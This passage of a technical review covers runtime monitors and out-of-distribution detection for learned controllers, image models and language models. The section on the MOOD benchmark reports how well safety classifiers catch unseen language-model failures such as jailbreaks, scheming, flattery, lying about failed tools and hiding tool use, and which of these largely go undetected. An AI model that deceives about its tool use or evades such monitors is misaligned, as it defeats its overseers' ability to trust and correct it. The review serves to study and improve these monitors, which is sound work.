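Only 475 of the 5,450 rejections, about 9%, are correct. For half of them to be correct at the same catch rate, the false rejection rate would have to fall below 0.5%. The detector still serves its main purpose, reducing the share of accepted inputs that lie outside the range from one in 200 to about one in 3,800. Whether that reduction justifies nearly 5,000 false rejections depends on the consequences of each interruption. That many one-second pauses would probably be acceptable for a robot arm, but that many aborted landings would not be acceptable for an aircraft.

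Published tests can hide this problem because they contain far too many anomalies. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found data sets where a single stretch marked as anomalous made up more than half of a test series, although the real share of anomalies in most settings is barely above zero. In a test with equal numbers of familiar and foreign inputs, 95% of the rejections by the detector above would be correct.

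Many researchers report AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random foreign input as stranger than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare foreign inputs are, so it is useful for comparing detectors, but an operator can't calculate the number of false alarms from it.

### When foreign inputs look more likely

A density model can assign higher density to inputs unlike its training data than to inputs that resemble it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and pictures of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. The new photographs averaged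 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 values, so the model assigned an average house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of an average CIFAR-10 photograph.

Two other types of density model trained on the photographs also assigned higher densities to the house numbers. A detector that used these models to reject low-density inputs would therefore have accepted the house numbers and rejected real photographs first. A flow trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher densities to the photographs.

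Part of the explanation is that data can almost never occur at the densest point of a distribution. In a normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every sample lies about 55 standard deviations away from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes rejecting inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. It also reports that results for the same pair of data sets can vary drastically from one model to another.

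The model may also be wrong. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example in which the best-fitting bell curve peaks at zero, although the data hardly ever fall there. Other researchers measured an image's complexity by its compressed file size and found that simple images tend to receive higher densities.

Better models would not remove the problem. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proved that even the true density does not determine which inputs are anomalous, because density depends on the variables used to describe the inputs. Suppose a car's test drives are spread evenly over speeds from 0 to 10 metres a second, so that every speed has the same density. If the same drives are described by braking distance, which grows with the square of speed, they are concentrated at short distances,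 and a drive at 10 metres a second has a tenth of the density of one at 1 metre a second. A density threshold would now reject the fastest drives first, although the drives themselves have not changed.

The general result uses the same idea. If an invertible function f re-describes the inputs, the density becomes p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|. For any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive minimum, Le Lan and Dinh construct an f that makes the new density equal to s(x) everywhere. Re-describing the inputs can therefore produce any ranking of them without losing information. They also show that two chosen points can swap densities while the overall distribution stays the same, which defeats the typicality test too.

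In one example that uses ordinary pixel values, nearly all the pixels in a picture are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The black pixels are spread over a thousand times as many colours as the white ones, so the two have equal density. A density threshold therefore rejects only the grey, although a viewer would pick out the white pixels as unusual.

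### How far the replies go

The reversal seems to be mainly a problem for images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested a normalizing flow on 47 tabular data sets, most with fewer than 100 columns. The flow had the highest average AUROC of 14 methods, at 0.86. They attribute this to tables having fewer values than images and weaker links between those values, since neighbouring pixels in an image are nearly always alike. The result is encouraging for checking the inputs of a controller like the one Lin and colleagues trained, which received ten numbers.

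Their definition of a reversal is lenient, though, because it requires most rival methods to do clearly better and so leaves out cases where everything fails. On one data set, the flow and most of its rivals did worse than guessing. An operator with that data would have no working detector.

Image researchers have had some success computing the density of a network's features instead of the pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) did this with several networks trained on unlabelled images in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. The average AUROC over four foreign collections was 0.93 with features from one network, DINOv2, but only 0.64 with features from another, MAE. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also reports that densities of features can match the leading detectors.

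The choice of network evidently matters a lot, as Le Lan and Dinh's proof suggests. The density model may matter less, since measuring the distance to the nearest training examples in DINOv2's features worked equally well. Despite the 0.93 result, the detector still accepted about a third of the foreign images at a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar ones.

Features can also leave out information the detector needs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used the Mahalanobis distance on its features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.54, hardly better than guessing. The network's training hadn't required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features barely captured the difference. Training on more varied images helps, but slowly. Even with the largest network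 they tested, a classifier could not fully separate the features of familiar and unfamiliar images after seeing labelled examples of both.

A density ratio avoids the dependence on units, because the stretching factor appears in both densities and cancels. Computing it requires the density of foreign inputs as well as p(x), so someone has to guess what those inputs will be. Bayes' rule combines this ratio with how common foreign inputs are to give the probability that an input is foreign, which p(x) alone cannot give. Li and colleagues give an example where familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data follow one centred on 2. The model whose density separates them best has its centre infinitely far to the left, which makes it a terrible description of the familiar data.

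Training a network on examples of foreign inputs helps much less if the examples are unlike the foreign inputs it later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters, which are too much like porcupines. Such examples may be good enough in a factory where only a few kinds of foreign object are likely, but on a public road the next strange object will probably not resemble the last one.

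### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2023) argue that a monitor should reject inputs the model gets wrong, which they call out of model scope, rather than unfamiliar inputs, because a model can err on a familiar input and be right on an unfamiliar one. In their experiments, very good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs gave a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors by those scores did not identify the best one for catching errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that classifiers usually get some of their training data wrong, so even training inputs can be out of model scope.

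A detector of unfamiliar inputs would also have needlessly stopped the driving policy on an empty road, where it did better than in its training traffic.

Li and colleagues tested detectors that rely on a model's confidence, using a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right on 96% of familiar examples. At a threshold that accepted 95% of those examples, the detectors also accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two unfamiliar datasets. Li and colleagues count all of these acceptances as failures. But SNLI has the same task with different sentences, so accepting its examples may have been correct. The task in QNLI is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and the model's three possible answers make little sense for that.

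Error detection still can't replace checks for unfamiliar inputs. These checks reject inputs that the tests left out, even if the controller would have handled many of them, so the measured failure rate still applies to the inputs that are accepted. An error monitor lowers the failure rate itself, but it learns from the mistakes and successes in its training data, so new conditions can make it unreliable along with the model it monitors.

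Some monitors combine the two aims. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes one that checks whether an image activates the internal features the model needs for its prediction. The monitor discards the prediction if those features are not activated, even if the image looks normal and the model's answer is confident.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

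*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) compares all three kinds of monitor on one task, in which a neural network draws a box around the runway in an image taken during landing. The network was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 others. By the paper's strict standard for the position of the box, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

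The ODD monitor checked whether the aircraft's distance, direction and attitude were within the limits of the permitted approach, such as a distance between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles. The monitor for unfamiliar data measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and rejected images with an extreme value for any of them. The error monitor recorded the ranges of the network's last internal values during correct detections and rejected results whose values fell outside those ranges. Other runway monitors use a calibrated estimate of the network's uncertainty instead.

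The first three columns below are percentages of all test images. The last follows from them.

| Monitor | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Model error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

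Together the monitors stopped nearly half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images, a loss of availability that Dario and colleagues consider too high for a safety-critical system. They take the combined result as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but rejecting 41% of images at random would have stopped about 41% of the errors. The ODD monitor and the monitor for unfamiliar data were barely better than chance at finding errors. The error monitor did better, since about 38% of the images it rejected were errors.

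The results also show that the same thresholds can reject a larger share of inputs in use than in training. If the cut-offs for each of the four image properties removed the top and bottom 1% of training images, the monitor would reject at most about 8% of those images. It rejected 19% of the images from the new runways.

The monitors ranked differently on damaged images. With mild random noise added, the network was wrong on 31.9% of images. The monitor for unfamiliar data rejected nearly all the images, including those the network got right, while the error monitor caught only about an eighth of the errors. Rejecting everything is reasonable when a camera is faulty and faults are rare. But the four properties are crude, and some damage hardly affects them. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the monitor for unfamiliar data caught fewer of these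 errors than random rejection at the same rate would have.

An operator could reasonably keep all three monitors, since the ODD monitor enforces the written range and the image check detects a broken camera. They add little for ordinary errors on ordinary images, where improving the network would probably help more.

### Unfamiliar conversations

For text, the corresponding question is whether a detector can help when a language model misbehaves in a way that its safety training did not cover. This is hard to test on commercial safety classifiers because their training data is not public. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own classifiers on a restricted set of about 85,000 conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests these classifiers on seven kinds of failure that the training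 set leaves out.

They added an unfamiliarity score to the classifier's score:

S(x) = S_classifier(x) + λ · S_unfamiliar(x).

The researchers chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, without using the unseen failures. The threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the recall (the percentage of unsafe conversations caught) of a classifier built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with nine billion parameters.

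| Kind of failure | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Lying about failed or missing tools | 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
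| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 | 89.7 |

Feng and colleagues report that average recall rose from 39% to 45%, or to 45.7% with both scores. Those averages include an eighth test set of familiar unsafe conversations, of which the classifier alone already caught 91%. Over the seven unseen kinds, recall rose from 31% to 39%, a useful gain for little extra compute. In another family of models, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters plus an unfamiliarity score did at least as well as a classifier about 20 times larger that had no such score.

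The gain is very uneven. Lies about tools, hidden tool use and insecure code still go almost undetected, and these are among the most important failures for a language-model agent. Perplexity probably misses them because it averages over all the tokens, and only a few are unusual. The last three kinds in the table start from ordinary prompts, so a check on the user's input alone would find nothing unusual. The MOOD detectors also read the model's replies.

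Harmless but unfamiliar text caused false alarms. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, which the training set did not cover. The classifier alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis distance added. If 2% of an operator's users wrote in Swahili, using the Mahalanobis distance would raise the overall false alarm rate from 1% to about 3% and block nearly all of those users.

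The same detector caught 1.8% of the insecure code, so it was far better at detecting a new language than a new kind of misconduct.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data behind the Mahalanobis distance cut the false alarms to 7.6% and left recall on the unseen failures unchanged. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove false alarms once they have confirmed that the inputs are benign. The fix takes little work, but it only makes the detector less likely to flag Swahili as unfamiliar. They did not test whether the classifier recognises an unsafe conversation in Swahili. It made no errors on the safe ones, but a classifier that never flagged anything in Swahili would get the same result. An operator who makes this change without such a test lets the detector accept inputs outside the validated range.

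### A gate built on internal features

For an agent with a narrow job, the operator mostly wants to know whether a request is in scope. Shaheen and Mendelson's *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) presents a gate that learns to judge this from in-scope examples alone. The gate uses sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a language model's internal values into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as company earnings or software updates.

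A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each layer, the gate averages the features over all tokens, discards those that are common in every kind of text, and keeps the ten strongest. From the in-scope examples it then counts how often feature i in one layer occurs with feature j in the next, which gives an estimated probability p(j | i). A new request scores

S(x) = average of −log p(j | i) over its pairs of active features and over all layers.

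A request whose concepts follow one another in unfamiliar ways gets a high score, and the gate rejects it.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared the gate with the likelihood ratio on Gemma 2 2B, a model with two billion parameters. These are AUROC scores:

| In scope | Out of scope | Gate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Requests about music, books and films | Requests about weather and restaurants | 0.97 | 0.97 |
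| One section of the news | The other three sections | 0.88–0.98 | 0.73–0.82 |
| 150 narrow kinds of request (CLINC150) | Other requests | 0.74 | 0.87 |

The likelihood ratio is almost perfect when the two groups come from different sources, where style alone can distinguish them. The gate did better on the news test, where all the articles share a style and differ only in topic. It did worst on CLINC150, whose in-scope requests range from banking questions to mechanical instructions. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that the features are too coarse to separate so many narrow purposes, so requests inside and outside the scope activate the same features. Using a larger model with nine billion parameters raised the gate's score on CLINC150 to 0.84 but lowered it on the music and news tests.

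Shaheen and Mendelson's gates accepted some out-of-scope articles that resembled in-scope ones. A gate trained on business news was most confident in accepting technology articles about Intel's profits and Gateway's quarterly loss. A gate trained on technology news accepted business articles about a new messaging server and a faster phone network. They regard many of these as true overlaps rather than mistakes. That is fair for news, where an editor could have put the article in either section. It is less reassuring for an agent whose scope depends on what a request asks for rather than on its topic. For example, a bank may let its agent explain an overdraft fee but not waive it, and the two requests would share most of their concepts. An agent told in plain words to refuse fee waivers can at least take that difference into account.

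## Keeping a controller inside the range over a whole run

A detector judges one input at a time, but in a closed loop each action helps determine the next input. A warehouse robot may have plenty of training data on driving into a narrow dead end and none on getting out. The inputs look familiar all the way in, but at the far end turning and reversing are both unfamiliar. Rejecting the input there is too late because the robot is already stuck. To stay inside its range for a whole run, a controller has to avoid actions that lead to such places, even when the actions themselves are familiar.

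### How small errors grow with the length of a run

Researchers have studied this kind of drift mainly in imitation learning, where a controller learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visited. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an earlier proof that the number of mistakes over a run of T steps can reach εT², rather than the roughly εT one might expect. After one mistake the learner may enter states that the expert never visited, and ε does not measure its error rate there.

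*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple way to see where the square comes from. The learner makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it is completely lost from then on, it loses all the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is

Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ (T − t + 1) ≈ εT²/2, as long as εT is small.

With ε = 0.1%, a run of 100 steps loses 4.9 steps on average, and doubling the run to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss to 18.8. If each mistake lost only one step, the average losses would be 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

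Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, puts the learner in control during data collection. The expert labels each state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken, the learner trains on the enlarged data set, and the cycle repeats. If the learner then errs at rate ε in the states it visits, the extra cost of a run is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide road, u is small because an expert can correct a swerve within a few steps, but beside a cliff it can be as large as the number of steps left, which makes the bound no better than before. DAgger also needs an expert available to label new states, and it widens the range instead of keeping the controller within it.

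Quadratic growth is a worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no algorithm can rule it out without further assumptions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, identify assumptions that do rule it out: the expert's actions follow a fixed rule, the learner can represent that rule, and the learner uses one policy for every step instead of learning each step separately. If the learner also trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability, its shortfall grows at most in proportion to T. If the total reward for a run is the same whatever its length, the shortfall need not grow at all, and it did not grow in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game.

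For physical controllers, error can grow much faster than quadratically in the worst case. A learner can exactly match an expert's choice between left and right, but its steering angle will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the run, even though disturbances die away by themselves and the expert acts smoothly. The proof uses pairs of systems that a learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations, where the control that stabilises one system destabilises the other. It covers every method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a smooth, deterministic policy. In a simulation of one such system, doing nothing ended up better than every learned policy.

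Some common practices in robotics reduced the error. One is to commit to four or eight actions at a time instead of reconsidering after each. Another is to use a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Demonstrations that spread widely around the expert's usual path help too. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, and its error did not grow, so the exponential case is probably not typical. But an operator who has only the demonstrations may be unable to tell which case applies.

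These results also mean that an error rate in a test report, if measured on an expert's recorded states, can't be taken as the error rate in the controller's own runs. The gap between the two can widen as the runs get longer. A language model that takes its own earlier output as input is in a similar loop.

### Lyapunov density models

*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) proposes allowing an action only if the controller can stay among familiar inputs indefinitely afterward. The method adapts the Lyapunov function from control theory, which assigns each state an energy so that at least one available action does not raise it. A system that starts below a given energy can therefore stay below it.

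Let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the controller takes action a in state s, and let P(s, a) be the probability density of that state and action in the training data. A Lyapunov density model is a continuous function G(s, a) that meets two conditions:

1. For every s and a, there is a next action a′ with G(f(s, a), a′) ≤ G(s, a).
2. For every s and a, G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a).

A high G means the controller is in an unfamiliar state or will reach one later. The first condition ensures that the controller can always act so that G doesn't rise, and the second ensures that a low G implies a high density.

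The main theorem follows from these conditions. Suppose an operator wants the density to stay at or above c, and the controller's first action satisfies G(s₀, a₀) ≤ −log c. By the first condition, the controller can choose each later action so that G does not increase. By the second condition, −log P(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ G(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ −log c at every step, so P(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ c throughout. Control theorists call the set of pairs with G ≤ −log c invariant because a controller inside it can always stay inside.

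Many functions meet both conditions. Setting G very high everywhere would do so, and would forbid every action at any useful threshold. The least restrictive choice is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(sₜ, aₜ).

The inner maximum is the unfamiliarity of the least familiar moment in each possible continuation. The outer minimum gives the continuation for which this value is lowest.

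Suppose the threshold density c is 0.1, so −log c is 2.30, and the controller can choose between two actions. Action 1 has density 0.3 now but leads only to states where every action has density 0.01. Action 2 has density 0.2 now, and the controller can stay at 0.2 afterwards.

| | Density now | Lowest density later | −log P now | G | One-step check | Lyapunov density model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
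| Action 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 1.20 | 4.61 | Allows | Rejects |
| Action 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61 | Allows | Allows |

A one-step check allows both actions, and a controller that simply preferred the more familiar one would choose action 1.

Nobody can search every infinite sequence of actions, so Kang and colleagues compute G by repeating a backup rule. They start with G₀(s, a) = −log P(s, a) and apply

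Gₖ₊₁(s, a) = max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of Gₖ(f(s, a), a′) }.

Each round accounts for one more step of the future. In the example, the first round raises the value of action 1 from 1.20 to 4.61 and leaves action 2 at 1.61. If the unfamiliar states were ten steps away, the increase would not appear until the tenth round. The values never fall from one round to the next, and they converge to G wherever G is finite.

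Kang and colleagues show that planning further ahead with the plain density check fails for any fixed planning distance H, even with perfect knowledge of the system and the data. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a line and gets more reward by moving right. For H steps in either direction, the data contain only moves away from the middle, all equally common. At the left end the agent can rest in a familiar state, while at the right end the data contain many different actions, each very rare. A planner that searches H steps ahead finds only familiar moves on the right, so it sends the agent that way. One step later, the rare states are within its planning distance, but the data contain no move back. The Lyapunov density model sends the agent left from the start.

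The size of the region a controller can stay inside depends on how the data was collected. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outwards unless something steadies it. The controller could remain in only a tiny part of the high-density region when the data came from small random actions, and in most of it when the data came from a noisy but stabilising controller. An engineer who wants to enforce a range this way should therefore record a system that is already holding steady, since a large collection of random behaviour may contain no region where the controller can stay.

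### What approximation error does to the guarantee

The theorem assumes that the engineer knows G exactly. In practice the engineer has to estimate P with a density model and apply the backup rule to recorded transitions, so errors in the density model carry over into G. One neural network learns G, and another learns to propose the action with the lowest G. Training also raises G for actions missing from the data, because the network might otherwise give them a low G.

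Kang and colleagues work out how much of the guarantee survives. Let ε_p be the largest error in the estimated log density, and let E be the combined error from fitting G. Then an action that passes the check still leaves open a continuation with

log P(sₜ, aₜ) ≥ log c − E·exp(ε_p)/c − ε_p.

E is the network's average fitting error multiplied by two quantities, plus a small remainder. The first quantity is the number of steps after which looking further ahead hardly changes G. The second is the system's recoverability, which is the largest factor by which the density can rise during a run.

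With c = 0.1 and ε_p = 0.1, a combined error of 0.05 lowers the guaranteed density from 0.1 to about 0.05. A combined error of 0.5 lowers it below 0.0004, which guarantees almost nothing. Because the formula divides the error by c, the same error weakens the guarantee more under a loose threshold than under a strict one.

Engineers sometimes add a discount γ slightly below 1 to the backup rule, so that later trouble counts for less. This makes the error analysis easier but weakens the guarantee over time. Even with no other errors, the guaranteed density after t steps is c raised to the power γ⁻ᵗ. For c = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.022 after 50 steps and 0.0019 after 100.

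The controller replans at every step, and each action that passes the check renews the guarantee, so it doesn't have to rely on a single check for the whole run. The corresponding bound for a plain density check ends at the planning distance. If the controller sees only part of the system's state, the bound for G gains another error term, because the same observation can then lead to different outcomes.

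### A hopper, a lunar lander and a glucose controller

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks: moving a one-legged hopping robot to a target, landing a spacecraft on a pad, and giving insulin to keep a patient's blood glucose near 140. The training data ranged from one million recorded transitions for glucose to 8.5 million for the hopper. In each task the controller used a learned model of the system to choose among random candidate actions, and a constraint ruled some of them out. The researchers compared four versions:

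- no constraint;
- a minimum density for the next action;
- a limit on how far five separately trained models of the system may disagree about the result (an ensemble);
- the Lyapunov density model.

In all three tasks, the Lyapunov density model had the highest median reward over five random seeds. The density and ensemble constraints did better than the controller without a constraint, which rarely succeeded.

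Two details of the set-up probably helped the new method. The controller planned only one step ahead, whereas Kang and colleagues mention 10 or 20 steps as typical. A density check covers only the planned steps, so a one-step plan limits it most. For the hopper and the lander, the researchers also marked the points where a run had ended early as low-density before they trained G. The density constraint used the unmodified density model, so G's training included some information about failures that the density model did not include. They made no such change for the glucose task, and the Lyapunov density model still performed better there.

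The threshold made a large difference. At the loosest setting, the hopper fell over because the controller exploited errors in its model of the system. At a middle setting, it hopped to the target. At the strictest, it stood still, which kept its inputs familiar but did not move it toward the target. The main comparison used the threshold that gave each method the best task results, but an operator has to choose one before deployment.

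The motionless hopper also shows that a minimum density is not enough. It receives only one kind of input for its whole run, so a failure rate measured over the full mix of hopping and stopping no longer applies.

*Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, uses Lyapunov density models to adapt a policy during use, after the policy has learned from recorded data.

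### Barriers learned from safe demonstrations

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learn a boundary around the demonstrations instead of a density for every state. They start from the control barrier function, a function B(x) that is zero or above inside a safe set and negative outside it. In its simplest form, the rule for actions is

dB/dt + κB ≥ 0, for some positive constant κ.

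With κ = 1 per second, B may fall by at most 2 per second when B = 2, by at most 0.1 per second when B = 0.1, and not at all at the boundary. A filter checks each action the task controller proposes and replaces any that breaks this rule with the nearest action that obeys it.

Designing such a function normally requires a known safe set and a known model of the system. Castañeda and colleagues learn both the function and the model from camera images of safe demonstrations. They train B to be positive in the demonstrated states. To get examples of states outside the demonstrated range without recording accidents, they pick actions the demonstrator would be unlikely to take, predict the next state, and train B to be negative there.

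They tried the filter in two simulations. In one, a robot heads straight for a goal in a room with an obstacle in the middle. In the other, a car drives at a constant speed into the corners of a corridor, and the task controller never steers. The percentages below are the share of time spent in collision or, for the robot, outside the room. The figures in brackets show how much the filter altered the controller's actions in total. The density and ensemble filters had three threshold settings each, and the table shows results for the setting with the fewest collisions.

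| Filter | Robot in a room | Car in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% (0) | 81.0% (0) |
| Ensemble | 42.9% (53) | 78.6% (43) |
| Density of the action | 2.5% (189) | 8.8% (751) |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% (109) | 1.6% (278) |

The barrier function had fewer collisions than the density filter and interfered much less. The filters it was compared with may look somewhat worse than they are, because they let the original action through when none of 200 sampled actions met the threshold. The demonstrations also had to exclude any state from which a crash was already unavoidable.

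Castañeda and colleagues state that their filter has no invariance guarantee. Training encourages the barrier conditions only at a finite set of sampled points, so the function can be wrong between them. A learned Lyapunov density model is also an approximation, but it comes with a bound on the effect of its errors. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) raises a related problem, that a certificate learned only where the data lie may fail in states that later policies reach. Its training method therefore adds states sampled uniformly from the whole operating region and states chosen to be as difficult as possible.

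### Steering back towards the demonstrations

A controller can also correct course after it begins to drift. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) does this for robot arms that learn from camera images. A diffusion policy learns from expert demonstrations alone, so that it copies good behaviour precisely. A separate model learns to predict the results of actions, and its training data include runs by partly trained versions of the policy, with their mistakes left in.

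During use, the system converts each camera image into a list of internal features z and measures the squared distance to the nearest expert example:

δ(z) = ‖z − z_nearest‖².

The policy acts as usual unless δ exceeds a threshold. When it does, the system adjusts the last few noise-removal steps to bring the predicted future state closer to an expert example.

Sun and Song compared success rates on five simulated benchmarks. On all but Libero-10, the policy was trained on only a fifth of the available demonstrations. The middle column shows results for a simpler remedy, retraining the policy on its own successful runs as well as the demonstrations.

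| Benchmark | Demonstrations only | Retrained on own successes | Latent policy barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| Tool Hang | 27% | 29% | 39% |
| Push-T | 51% | 59% | 65% |
| Libero-10 | 65% | 71% | 75% |

The barrier improved on the original policy by 9 to 17 percentage points, but on retraining by only 0 to 10 points. Its advantage on Tool Hang shrank as the number of demonstrations grew, which suggests that it is most useful when data are scarce. On a real robot that stretches a belt over two pulleys, successes rose from 22 to 30 out of 40 attempts. In another real task, the robot needed a cup and a saucer, but both were outside the camera's view at the start. The original policy moved the robot further away until a joint reached its limit, while the steered robot tilted the camera down and found them.

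Sun and Song say that their method corrects only short-term deviations close to the demonstrations. It also looks only a fixed distance ahead, so in principle, like a density check, it can miss a dead end that lies further off.

In *GUARD*, Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2026) score how unusual each state is, then train a value function to estimate the total of these scores over the rest of the run, with later scores counting for less. The value function also includes a reward for completing the task. They tested the system on four simulated robot-hand tasks, with and without random noise in the actions.

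| Method | Average success | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60% | 41% |
| Latent policy barrier | 64% | 47% |
| Value function with task reward only | 66% | 50% |
| Steering by the immediate anomaly score | 72% | 52% |
| GUARD | 96% | 80% |

Adding the anomaly scores to the value function raised success by 30 points in both conditions, which is strong evidence that staying near familiar states helps. The 24-point lead over steering by the immediate score is harder to interpret because GUARD also used the task reward and trained online. A version that accounted for future anomalies without using the task reward would have separated these effects. The latent policy barrier did poorly here, perhaps because contact between fingers and objects is hard to predict.

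Errors in prediction can also make a filter too permissive. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a learned model that, given an unfamiliar situation, predicted that the robot would jump from a failure straight to a safe position. A filter relying on this prediction would treat the situation as safe. A filter can be too strict as well. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that when a network compresses camera images into a few features, a safe state and an unsafe one can end up with the same features. The filter must then either block the safe state or allow the unsafe one.

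### When the system itself changes

All of these methods learn how the system responds to actions, and they can fail when that response changes. Gupta and colleagues trained GUARD entirely in simulation, then ran it on a real robot hand holding a screwdriver, with 20 attempts per method on each task. Success at rotating the screwdriver rose from 20% to 60%, and success at pointing it downwards rose from 70% to 95%. With the palm facing up, success fell from 30% to 10%. The real screwdriver often twisted during the movement in a way it rarely did in simulation, and the researchers think the value function could not predict this.

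Systems also change during use as parts wear out or engineers replace them. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, studied what this does to a shield, a component that overrides a learned controller's unsafe actions. Their simulated vehicle drives to a goal among ten round obstacles. The shield keeps its distance from each obstacle at or above the braking distance,

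d ≥ m·v²/(2F),

where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. The researchers trained the controller with m = 1 and F = 2. At a speed of 2, the shield then requires a distance of 1. If wear halves the braking force, the vehicle needs a distance of 2, but a shield with the old value still lets it come within 1. Even with full braking from there, it hits the obstacle at about 70% of its original speed.

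Stolz and colleagues varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and the braking force from 0.5 to 3.5, and ran five trained controllers for 100 episodes at each setting. With the outdated shield, the vehicle collided mainly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high. Updating the numbers in the shield eliminated the collisions at every setting without changing the learned controller. When the brakes were weak, the updated shield intervened more often, which hurt task performance. Retraining the controller made little difference at most settings, though the researchers expect it to matter more in complex systems.

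The shield's intervention rate was a poor sign of trouble. The shield intervened more when the vehicle was lighter or had stronger acceleration, yet the vehicle reached its goal about as often or more often. An operator who watched only for a rise in interventions would therefore have raised false alarms.

In the experiment, the shield received the exact new mass and braking force, and the simulation had no noise. On a real vehicle, someone would first have to notice the change and measure the worn brakes. A shield that allows for a range of braking forces needs less exact information, but a range wide enough to cover large changes would make the shield too cautious.

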